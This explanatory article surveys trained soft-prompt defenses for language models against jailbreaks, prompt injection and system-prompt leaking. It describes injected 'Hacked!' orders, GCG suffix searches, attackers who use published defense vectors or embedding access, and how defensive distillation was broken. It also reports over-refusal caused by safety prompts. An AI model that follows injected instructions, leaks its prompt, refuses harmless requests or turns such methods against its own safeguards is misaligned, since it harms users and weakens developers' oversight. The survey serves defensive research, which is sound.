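# How learned soft-prompt defenses hold up against adaptive attackers who know them

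## What is a learned soft-prompt defense, and whom should it stop?

A learned soft-prompt defense is a short sequence of trained vectors (lists of numbers) that a developer adds to the input of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to make the model resist attacks. The defense is small, and a developer can add or remove it without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers have proposed such defenses against users who want forbidden answers, outsiders who hide commands in web pages and emails, and people who want to copy an application's hidden instructions. Whether the defense stops a determined attacker depends a good deal on what that attacker can see and send.

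### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token an ID number. The model uses the ID to look up a row in a table. That row, a vector often several thousand numbers long, is the token's embedding. Everything after the look-up is arithmetic on embeddings, and it works just as well on vectors that never came from the table, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a manual page for vLLM, a program that runs language models.

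Prompt tuning uses that freedom. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) wrote an input of n tokens as a matrix X with n rows, one embedding per row. They stacked a second matrix P on top, with p rows of the same width, and fed the model the combined matrix [P; X]. Training raises the probability of a desired output Y given [P; X]. The error signal runs back through the whole frozen model, but the optimizer changes only the numbers in P. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors had 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues were looking for an efficient way to teach one model many tasks, not for a security defense.

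A defense keeps the machinery and changes the goal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, write t for the trained vectors and x for the embedded input, and minimize

−log p(y | [t; x]),

where y is the response that a well-behaved model should give. If x contains a hidden command, y is still the answer to what the user asked. After training, t is a constant, and the same few vectors stand in front of every input.

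People cannot read a learned soft prompt. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to their trained vectors, they found clusters of related words but no intelligible instruction. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that, for a given task and any text, there is a soft prompt that does the task well and whose nearest words spell out that text. A developer therefore learns little about what the vectors do from their nearest words, and has to test them to find out.

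### What it changes, and who can take it off

The simplest alternative is a safety prompt in which the developer asks the model in plain words to ignore harmful instructions. Ostermann, Baum and colleagues (2024) call this "begging" in *Soft Begging* and think it rarely works. The prompt changes only the text before the user's message, and the developer can delete it at any time.

Fine-tuning, the heavier alternative, changes the model's weights by training it further. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to its cost and to the risk of catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses general ability as it learns the new behavior. Companies that host applications also often run many products on one model, and Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World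 LLM-Based Applications*, point out that retraining it for one product could harm the others.

An optimizer shapes a soft prompt, as in fine-tuning, but the soft prompt is part of the input, like a written prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that the model provider publish the vectors and let each developer decide whether to put them in front of the input. Developers can't turn off a defense that the provider has fine-tuned into the model's weights.

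A soft prompt takes less storage than a fine-tuned model and is easier to deploy, but training it saves little computation. Chen and colleagues put the computation at about the same as for fine-tuning, because the gradients have to pass through the entire model either way. Ostermann and colleagues, by contrast, expected a soft prompt to train orders of magnitude faster than a model.

An ordinary user of someone else's service can't remove any of these safeguards and can only try to persuade the model to comply despite them. Someone who runs their own copy can immediately remove the written prompt or the soft prompt. They can also train away the refusals that fine-tuning added, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists as "fine-tuning circumvention".

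### Three threats

In a **jailbreak**, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Suppose a company trains its assistant not to write insults, and a user gets the assistant to write a rude limerick about a colleague by presenting the request as lines for a play.

In a **prompt injection**, the user is honest and so is the company that runs the system. The malice comes from a third party, who has planted an instruction in a web page, a document or an email that the model takes in while it works for the user. Chen and colleagues test this with a harmless case. A user asks for the grammar of a short paragraph to be corrected, and somebody has added to the paragraph an order to print the word "Hacked!". The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model through one channel, as NIST explains. (Some authors also speak of "direct"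 prompt injection when users themselves type the overriding instruction. Here the term covers only the third-party case.)

**Prompt leaking** tries to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The attacker is again the user, but the victim is the developer. For example, a cooking app's competitor might question the app's chatbot until it reveals the instructions that give it its style.

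The correct behavior also differs, which affects how one trains and scores a defense. A model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it faces an injection it should still correct the grammar for the honest user and treat the planted order as more text to correct.

### Attack success rate and utility

Most tests of a defense measure two quantities. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. Utility is how well the defended model does its ordinary work. Both are needed because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but no utility.

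Attack success and utility both depend on how they are measured. In the "Hacked!" test, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply begins with that word. In their other tests, a second language model judges whether the reply carried out the planted instruction. To measure utility, they have a judge model compare the defended model's answers to 805 ordinary requests with a reference model's answers, and they report how often the defended model wins. Obidov and colleagues also test benign requests that sound harmful, which a model with an overly sensitive defense will refuse.

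A tester who runs several attacks can report the ASR of the best single attack, or count a case as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeed on 30 percent of the cases, with no case in common, the first method gives an ASR of 30 percent, but an attacker who can try both will break 60 percent of the cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, recommends the second, stricter method.

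### A ladder of attackers

Calling a defense "robust" means little without saying which attackers it should withstand. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For soft-prompt defenses, knowledge and capabilities define four levels of attacker, from weakest to strongest.

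| Attacker | Knows | Can send | Where this attacker turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strings only | Attacks that worked on other systems | Those strings, unaltered | Tests on a ready-made set of attacks |
| Queries and outputs (black-box) | What the defended system returns | Any text, revised after each reply | Public chatbots and applications |
| Weights and defense vectors, text input only (white-box) | The model, its gradients and t | Any text | An open model with published vectors, running on someone else's server |
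| Embedding access | The model, its gradients and t | Any vectors, as well as text | A server that accepts embeddings, or the attacker's own machine |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attackers into those who see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs and those who see only the finished text. Yang and colleagues, who study prompt leaking, assume an attacker who sees only text but can ask unlimited questions.

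Chen and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the user's instruction, the prompt format and the embeddings of the defensive vectors. This attacker can write into the outside data but cannot alter the vectors. Obidov and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the weights, but let the attacker change only the user's input. An attacker could plausibly have this much knowledge. If a company publishes an open model and its defensive vectors, anyone can run them together at home, search for a text that breaks the defense, and send that text to a service that uses the same model and vectors.

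Embedding access is rarer in commercial services. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) observe in *Soft Prompt Threats* that most of these services accept only natural language, whereas anyone running an open model can write to its embedding space directly. The vLLM server has an option to accept embeddings over the network, but its manual tells operators to enable it only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. People who run the model on their own machine can leave out the defensive vectors. A soft-prompt defense can therefore constrain attackers with embedding access only when someone else controls the machine and puts t in front of their input.

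### Why the idea is attractive

Up to the white-box level of access, the defender can choose any vectors, but the attacker has to type, so every vector the attacker contributes is a row of the embedding table. Ostermann and colleagues argue from this difference that control through parameters can be assumed to beat control through text. They offer this as a conjecture and have no experiment to support it.

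*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks three ways of steering a frozen model by expressive power. Text prompts are the least expressive, because each of their vectors must be the embedding of a real word. Embeddings that can take any value come next, and trained vectors inserted at every layer are the most expressive. A soft prompt of five vectors can do anything a written safety prompt of five tokens can, since its vectors could be set to the embeddings of those tokens.

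But that compares two defenses. It doesn't show that the soft prompt beats a hostile text, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The attacker is limited to real tokens, but this limit is loose because a 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take 10^100 forms. The attacker also has the advantage of moving second, since the defender must choose one t for all inputs before the attacker searches, for just one x, for the added text a that makes the bad output most likely given [t; x; a].

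### Why the attacker gets to know the defense

A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defense under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimized against that defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* contains the classic formulation, in which the attacker starts once the defense is fully specified, uses what they know of it, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defense, the attacker can adapt to the new version.

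The line between the two is slightly blurred. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box search that swaps tokens one at a time to make a target output more likely, does optimize against the defense when it is run on a model with t in place. But Nasr and colleagues would not call the test adaptive if the tester used the algorithm unchanged and gave it a small computing budget. Carlini and colleagues similarly object to default settings, which other researchers tuned on other defenses. An attack with those settings may fail for reasons that have little to do with security. The usual example is gradient masking, where a defense only makes the gradients useless to the search.

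In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, which is small and easy to change, has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows the defense. They argue in part that a defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, whereas success against an ignorant attacker is almost no evidence that it will withstand an informed one. They call success against an ignorant attacker a bare minimum. Some recent work still doesn't test against informed attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense that rewrites the user's prompt, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defense, attackers who know that there is one, and attackers who know the exact rule and optimize against it.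 Its experiments test only unaware attackers, and it disclaims robustness against those who know the rule.

Secrets also leak. Yang and colleagues found leaked system prompts containing a platform's rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, which is information an adaptive attacker would want. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control, and adds that attackers can work out many of its rules just by using the application.

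To serve as the key, the vectors in t would have to meet two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker with query access must not be able to extract any information about it. The vectors are passably easy to replace, since Chen and colleagues trained a set in about an hour on four data-center processors, though a new set from the same recipe might well share the old one's weak spots. The second condition is harder to meet. The vectors influence every reply, so every reply carries some trace of them, and an attacker doesn't need the exact numbers if they can learn which requests get through. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the attacker has nothing to extract, because the provider publishes the vectors with the model. It doesn't help that people can't read the vectors, because an attacker who has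 t can load it into the model and use the gradients instead.

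## How are the defensive vectors trained?

To use the loss −log p(y | [t; x]), designers must choose which inputs x to train on and where to get the good answers y. Some designs drop this loss and train on what happens inside the model instead of on its answers. In either case, most designers use separate portions of the data or separate loss terms for attack resistance and utility.

### Training on the right answer

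Ostermann and colleagues proposed the simplest recipe. Each training example consists of a clean prompt, the same prompt with an attack in it, and the model's output for each. The optimizer adjusts the soft prompt until the model answers the attacked prompt as it answered the clean one. Developers could also train one soft prompt per type of attack and fuse them, or have a filter recognize the type and pick the matching soft prompt. They call this whole proposal "soft begging" and did not test it.

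Chen and colleagues built a working defense on much the same idea. Their DefensiveToken guards against prompt injection. It takes its loss and training data from StruQ, an earlier defense that fine-tunes the whole model to separate the user's instruction from outside data. The raw material is Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of about 51,000 instructions with answers, which they prepare in two steps:

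1. They discard the collection's answers and have the undefended model write its own answer to every instruction.
2. They leave half of the examples as they are and plant an injection in the data of the other half, choosing between two types of injection with equal probability.

The target y is always the answer the model gave before the injection was added. The clean half of the data and the use of the model's own answers are both meant to preserve utility. If Alpaca's answers were the targets, the optimizer would also push the vectors toward imitating Alpaca's style. The clean examples require almost no change when the model wrote the targets itself.

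Training starts from five vectors of random numbers and makes one pass through the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 20,480 numbers in total. The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. On the "Hacked!" test, the ASR was 23.6 percent at a learning rate of 0.01, 0.5 percent at 0.1, and 3.4 percent at 1. Five sets of vectors trained separately at the chosen rate gave similar results, with ASRs between 1.5 and 4.2 percent when tested on 9,100 injections.

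The StruQ loss only raises the probability of the right answer, while the loss from SecAlign, another fine-tuning defense, also penalizes the answer the attacker wants. When Chen and colleagues trained a single vector with the SecAlign loss, the ASR on the "Hacked!" test fell to zero, but the model's win rate on ordinary requests also fell, from 29.1 to 18.7 percent. With five vectors the win rate was 26.8 percent, still below the 28.5 percent achieved with the StruQ loss. They concluded that a few vectors are not enough to learn SecAlign's harder objective.

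The next table gives their static results, in percent, without and with the five vectors. TaskTracker has 31,000 cases, each with a different injection, sometimes in the middle of the data. In InjecAgent, the model uses software tools, and an attack succeeds when the model calls the tool the attacker named.

| Model | ASR, "Hacked!" test | ASR, TaskTracker | ASR, InjecAgent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
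| Llama 3 8B | 51.4 → 0.5 | 16.4 → 0.27 | 29.6 → 2.7 | 26.5 → 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 → 0.5 | 26.6 → 0.19 | 33.0 → 0.6 | 29.1 → 28.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.6 → 4.8 | 27.7 → 0.27 | 20.3 → 1.6 | 30.7 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 → 1.0 | 37.2 → 0.25 | 23.5 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 34.2 |

On TaskTracker the average ASR with the vectors is 0.24 percent. Fine-tuned models got between 0.20 and 0.51 percent, and three defenses that add written text stayed above 11 percent. The average win rate hardly moved, and on a second set of requests it slipped from 52.3 to 51.1 percent. So against injections written in advance, five vectors did about as well as retraining the model, at almost no cost in utility. (An attack optimized against the vectors succeeded far more often.)

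Results are less even on InjecAgent, whose long tool-use prompts look least like the training data. Qwen2.5 still called the attacker's tool in 15.8 percent of cases. Fine-tuning all of its weights with the same loss and data reduced that to 0.5 percent.

In *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models* (2026), Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina tested defensive vectors on injections in languages absent from the training data. They trained five vectors for each of three small models on 45,000 medical questions in Portuguese, half of them with injections, and translated the injections in 4,375 test questions into Spanish, French, English and German. On Qwen2.5 7B, the vectors cut the ASR from 99.6 to 3.5 percent in Portuguese and from 99.2 to 1.7 percent in English. In Spanish, French and German, the ASR fell from between 44 and 48 percent to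 3.4 percent or less. The vectors worked much less well on Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, where 18.5 percent of the Portuguese injections and 26 percent of the Spanish ones still succeeded.

The vectors evidently don't depend on Portuguese wording. But the attacks were static, and the tests in new languages used the same seven attack types as training. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues also measured success by looking for a fragment such as "hack" in the reply, which works only for injections that demand a particular word.

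### Training on the model's internal state

Training with a loss on answers requires many examples with good answers. DRO (Directed Representation Optimization), a defense against harmful requests, needs only labeled questions because it trains on the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes at every token position and passes to the next layer.

The idea came from a study of ordinary written safety prompts, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024). Zheng, Yin and colleagues considered two reasons such prompts might help. The prompt might help the model recognize a harmful request, or the model might recognize it anyway and the prompt might just make refusal more likely. They had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of "How to" questions, with a harmless and a harmful question in each pair built on the same verb. One pair asks about constructing a bridge and constructing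 a false story to deceive people. They gave the questions to eight chat models with about 7 billion weights each and examined the hidden state of the last input token in the top layer.

The harmful questions were already separate from the harmless ones, and adding a safety prompt didn't noticeably increase the separation. It moved both groups in similar directions, toward the region where the model refuses, which also explains false refusals. Llama 2 refused 4 percent of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21 percent with its official one.

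DRO tries to push the two groups in opposite directions. It works as follows:

1. For every question, with no safety prompt and with each of three written ones, sample 20 answers and record how often the model refuses.
2. Compress the hidden state h of the last input token to four numbers, g(h), with principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
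3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts refusal from the four numbers. Its weights w point in the direction in which refusal becomes more likely, which Zheng and colleagues call the refusal direction.
4. Start the soft prompt from the embeddings of a written safety prompt, and write h₀ for the hidden state that this prompt produces. As the vectors change, measure for each question how far its hidden state has moved along the refusal direction:

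Δ = w · (g(h) − g(h₀)).

The main loss is −log σ(Δ) for a harmful question and −log σ(−Δ) for a harmless one, where σ is the logistic function. It falls when a harmful question moves along w or a harmless one moves the opposite way. A second term has the same form but uses a direction fitted to harmfulness rather than refusal.

The third term protects utility. The other two constrain only four of the thousands of dimensions, so training could destroy the information in the rest. DRO therefore adds β‖Uᵀ(h − h₀)‖²/n, where n is the number of dimensions in h, Uᵀ selects the remaining n − 4 dimensions, and β is 0.001. Training on 200 questions takes 160 steps.

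Zheng and colleagues tested the result on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. They started from Llama 2's official safety prompt and averaged the results over the eight models. Compliance was 49.4 percent without a safety prompt, 10.3 percent with the written one and 1.4 percent with DRO. Compared with the written prompt, DRO also reduced false refusals on a new set of harmless questions from 7.1 to 2.0 percent and raised the win rate on ordinary requests slightly, from 62.5 to 63.5 percent. The win rate without any safety prompt was 65.9 percent. Without the third term, DRO's win rate fell to 52.6 percent, but the harmfulness term made little difference.

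Zheng and colleagues also trained a soft prompt on the same 200 questions with a loss on the text of the answers. It left compliance with AdvBench at 6.8 percent and lowered the win rate to 56.3 percent. That favors DRO when data are scarce, but it isn't a fair test of answer-based training in general, since Chen and colleagues had about 250 times as many examples. DRO depends on carefully matched questions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the harmful "How to" questions with commands from AdvBench, the win rate dropped to 59.0 percent, probably because the harmful and harmless groups now also differed in grammar and the fitted direction picked up some of that difference.

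The jailbreak test used suffixes that the GCG optimizer had found on Llama 2, appended to requests for all eight models. Compliance was 54.1 percent without a safety prompt, 13.3 percent with the written prompt and 3.1 percent with DRO. The attack was static because nobody searched for suffixes with the DRO vectors in place.

A design from Google works with a related internal signal. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, compare the vector a that enters a layer's feedforward part (the part that processes each position separately) without the safety instruction with the corresponding vector b when the instruction is there. They summarize the instruction's strength as

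λ = (b · a) / ‖a‖²,

which is 1 if the instruction changes nothing in the direction of a. Their loss adds up −λ², averaged over harmful questions, and ρ(1 − λ²)², averaged over harmless ones. It strengthens the instruction where it should act and silences it elsewhere, and the number ρ sets the balance.

Varying ρ shows how the two aims compete. On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the written instruction gave an ASR of about 14 percent on plain harmful requests and a false-refusal rate of about 20 percent. With ρ at 5 or below, training cut the ASR to under 2 percent, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. With ρ at 1,000 or above, the model behaved much as it had before training. The best soft prompt between these settings lowered both rates by a modest 4 percentage points or so, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 1 to 7 points. Dherin and colleagues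 present the method as a tool for study rather than a competitor to other defenses. In their comparison, DRO seemed to give larger reductions but to generalize less well.

### Keeping attention on a written instruction

To prevent prompt leaking, developers often add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Yang and colleagues found such sentences in about 52 percent of the applications that leaked their prompts. To find out why the sentences failed, they examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next output token. In successful attacks, most of the attention went to the attacker's message and very little to the defensive sentence, while in failed attacks it was more balanced. They called this difference "attention drift" and found it from the first output token. The evidence is a correlation, and the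 drift could partly be a result of the model already complying with the attacker.

Their defense, AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring), keeps the written system prompt and the defensive sentence, and places a soft prompt between that sentence and the user's message. The defensive sentence must contain a fixed refusal phrase. In their example it is "Sorry, bro! Not possible." The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

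- **Attention.** For ordinary questions, the term is −log(A_def / (A_user + ε)). A_def is the average attention that the first output token gives to a token of the defensive sentence in the last layer, A_user is the same for the user's message, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
- **Refusal.** For attacks, the term is the negative log-probability of the refusal phrase.
- **Utility.** For ordinary questions, the term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-token probabilities without any defense and with it.

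The attention term uses no attacks because Yang and colleagues wanted a general tendency to attend to the defensive sentence, and feared that training on attacks would tie it to particular phrasings. The utility term limits how much this tendency changes ordinary answers. The training set has only 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of truthfulness, and 20 attacks written by GPT-4. But each soft prompt fits only one system prompt, so the provider has to repeat the training for every application, which takes about nine minutes each time on one data-center processor.

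Yang and colleagues tested AREA on 50 system prompts with 200 attacks per model. Instead of reporting an ASR, they had a judge model score leakage from 1 to 10. The three models scored between 4.7 and 6.1 with the defensive sentence alone, and between 1.4 and 2.1 with AREA. The quality of ordinary answers, also scored out of 10, fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points. An optimizer generated some of the attacks, but its developers had released them earlier, so this test was static as well.

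Two alternatives to AREA, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the written system prompt with trained vectors, which leaves no text to reveal. They leaked slightly less than AREA, with leakage scores near 1.1 on the two Llama models, but their answers were much worse, scoring 4.0 to 5.3 points against AREA's 6.5 to 7.1. An application's instructions can include many rules, and a few hundred training examples won't cover them all. Keeping the written prompt avoids that problem but leaves secret text in the input that an attacker could extract.

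Yang and colleagues also tried AREA in three realistic applications, but the software framework they used accepts only text, so they had to convert the soft prompt into ordinary tokens. This text version still reduced leakage, but the trial did not test the vectors themselves.

### A different vector for each input

The soft prompts described so far are the same for every message. Obidov and colleagues argue that fixed prompts can't adapt to varied inputs, and their DDPO (Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization) computes a new vector for each one. It first finds the layer where the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts are least similar, which in their models was between 62 and 81 percent of the way through. For each prompt, a small neural network then computes one vector from the last token's hidden state at that layer. DDPO inserts this vector as an extra position in the layer's output,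 which the remaining layers process as usual. The vector stays the same for the whole answer.

Training updates only the small network. Its loss has one term for harmful prompts, the negative log-probability of a standard refusal, and one for benign prompts, the negative log-probability of a helpful answer. This is answer-based training again, but it trains a rule for making vectors. In effect, the network works much like a classifier that reads the model's internal representation of whether a prompt is harmful and, if so, inserts a signal to refuse. The drawback is that DDPO can no longer be applied through the input alone, because whoever runs the model has to access its intermediate layers.

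Obidov and colleagues trained DDPO on 50 jailbreaks, some generated by GCG and some written by people. They tested it on 230 new prompts for each of nine types of attack, seven of which were not in the training data. The table compares DDPO with DRO, in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | ASR: no defense | ASR: DRO | ASR: DDPO | MMLU: no defense | MMLU: DRO | MMLU: DDPO |
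|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 65.5 | 47.2 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5 | 40.1 | 0.4 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4 | 16.2 | 0.7 | 54.7 | 33.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 50.2 | 33.9 | 50.1 |
| Openchat 7B | 71.2 | 62.9 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 45.9 | 60.9 |

DDPO performs much better, and the gap is widest on the models with the weakest safety training. It also answered 95 percent of 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous, against 89 percent for DRO. Its advantage seems to come from adapting to the input. When Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer, the ASR was 47 percent on Vicuna and 79 percent on Openchat.

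Obidov and colleagues measured much higher compliance with DRO than its inventors, Zheng and colleagues, even though both groups tested the same version of Openchat. In Zheng's study, the model with DRO complied with 1 percent of plain harmful requests and 4 percent of requests with GCG suffixes. In Obidov's, it complied with 24 and 58 percent. The attacks were about equally strong on the undefended model, succeeding 78 and 67 percent of the time in the first study and 63 and 69 percent in the second. Different requests, different suffixes, a different judge or a weaker training run could each explain the gap. The results for utility also differ, with large losses on MMLU in the second study but no sign of such losses in the first study's win rate. A low ASR on one set of prepared attacks is thus a poor guide to the ASR on another, even for the same defense and model. The only figures for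 DDPO come from its developers, who don't report optimizing any attack against the small network.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) does away with training in advance. For each prompt, it leaves the tokens alone and adjusts the matrix of their embeddings, X, until the model's answer looks safe. To measure the harmfulness of the answer, Φ(X), the method generates an answer, sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores 13 categories of harm between 0 and 1, and takes the highest score.

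The moderation service supplies no gradient, so the method estimates one. It adds random noise Uᵢ, scaled by a small number μ, to N copies of the embeddings, generates and scores an answer for each copy, and computes

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ.

In this average, noise gets a positive weight if it made the answer more harmful and a negative weight if it made the answer safer. A step against g therefore tends to lower the score. The method fixes the length of each step and keeps the embeddings close in direction to the originals. It stops when the score falls below 0.1 or after ten steps. The changes are so small that each embedding is still nearest to its original token.

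The moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, before the procedure and none after it. The count also fell to zero for three of the other four models. For Gemma 3 1B it fell from 278 to 59, which Saglam and Kalogerias attribute to the model's limited safety training or its short embeddings. Optimizing a prompt took 12 to 28 seconds on average, though for Llama only about one prompt in nine needed optimizing.

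These results are weaker evidence than they look. The method minimizes the moderation score and stops when it is low, and the same moderation service then counts the flagged answers, so a count near zero is almost guaranteed. Only a different judge could show whether the answers had become safe or just scored below this service's threshold. Each answer was also only 128 tokens long, so the evaluation missed any harm that would have appeared later. It is also unclear how much the gradient contributes, since Llama's results barely changed with the number of noisy copies. A useful baseline would generate several answers from noisy embeddings and keep the one with the lowest score, but none of the three rival defenses in the study does that. For utility, the study reports that moderation scores on 210 benign prompts did not rise, which is little evidence that the answers were still useful.

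### The designs side by side

None of these designs trains the vectors against an attacker who responds to them as they change, unlike RPO and PAT, two defenses that optimize ordinary text.

| Design | Threat | Position of the vectors | Fixed or input-dependent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft begging (untested) | Prompt injections and jailbreaks | Before the prompt | Fixed, perhaps one soft prompt per type of attack | Match the clean answer on attacked prompts |
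| DefensiveToken | Prompt injections | Before the whole input | Fixed | Negative log-probability of the undefended model's answer to the clean input |
| DRO | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | In place of a written safety prompt | Fixed | Movement along or against the refusal direction, a similar harmfulness term, and a penalty on other movement |
| Safety Operator | Harmful requests | In place of a written safety instruction, or after it | Fixed | Strong effect of the instruction on harmful requests, weak effect on harmless ones |
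| AREA | Prompt leaking | Between the defensive sentence and the user's message | Fixed, one soft prompt per system prompt | Attention to the defensive sentence, probability of the refusal phrase, and closeness to undefended answers |
| DDPO | Jailbreaks | Inside the model, after a middle or late layer | Input-dependent, from a small network | Negative log-probability of a refusal or a helpful answer |
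| Test-Time Safety Alignment | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | In place of the prompt's own embeddings | Input-dependent, from a new search each time | Highest moderation score of the answer |

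## Why did earlier defenses fail once attackers studied them?

Nearly all the low attack success rates for soft-prompt defenses come from static attacks. The same kind of evidence repeatedly misled researchers who tried to protect image classifiers in the 2010s. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. These defenses often failed for the same reasons, some of which could also apply to language models.

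An image classifier computes a probability for each class, such as "car" or "cat", and answers with the likeliest. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers cap the alteration at a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so each color value may move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the original image and repeats

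xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here L measures the classifier's error on the true label y, the gradient ∇L gives how fast L changes with each color value, α is the step size, and Proj moves any value beyond the limit back to it. Defenders report accuracy under attack, the share of images the classifier still gets right. An ordinary network that classifies 95 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly gets almost none right under PGD.

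PGD relies entirely on the gradient of the loss, ∇L. If a defense makes that gradient useless, PGD fails and the model's accuracy looks high, even though a different search could still find an image that fools the model within the allowed perturbation limit.

### A saturated softmax

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) set out to shrink a classifier's gradients. They reasoned that steep gradients let an attacker change the output with a small alteration to the input, so a classifier with flatter gradients should be harder to fool.

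The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation uses it as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, for example 100.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for every training image.
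3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Put the second network to use with T set back to 1.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of a known attack from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. It shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a simpler, single-step attack.

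The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the gradients had vanished. Training divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. At T = 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When T goes back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down and the softmax saturates, with one probability at almost exactly 1 and the rest at almost exactly 0.

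A made-up case with two classes shows why this stops an attack without removing the adversarial example. Suppose an ordinary network sees a handwritten 7 and gives "7" a logit 3 points higher than "1", and altering the image in a certain way narrows this gap by 1 point per step. In a distilled network with logits 100 times as large, the gap starts at 300 points and the same alteration narrows it by 100 points per step.

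| Steps taken | Gap, ordinary network | Probability of "1" | Gap, distilled network | Probability of "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.047 | 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 4 | −1 | 0.73 | −100 | almost 1 |

Four steps can fool either network. At the starting point, the probability p of "1" grows at p(1 − p) times the rate at which the gap between the logits narrows. This gives a gradient of 0.045 per step for the ordinary network and 5 × 10⁻¹²⁹ for the distilled one. These programs use 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the distilled network's gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If the attacker divides the distilled network's logits by 100 before the softmax, the gap becomes 3, as in the ordinary network, and the gradient returns to 0.045.

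Carlini and Wagner added this division and two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack made the distilled MNIST network give a chosen wrong answer for 96.4 percent of images, altering 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86 percent of images against an undistilled network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation does harm, but it leaves little reason to think distillation helps.

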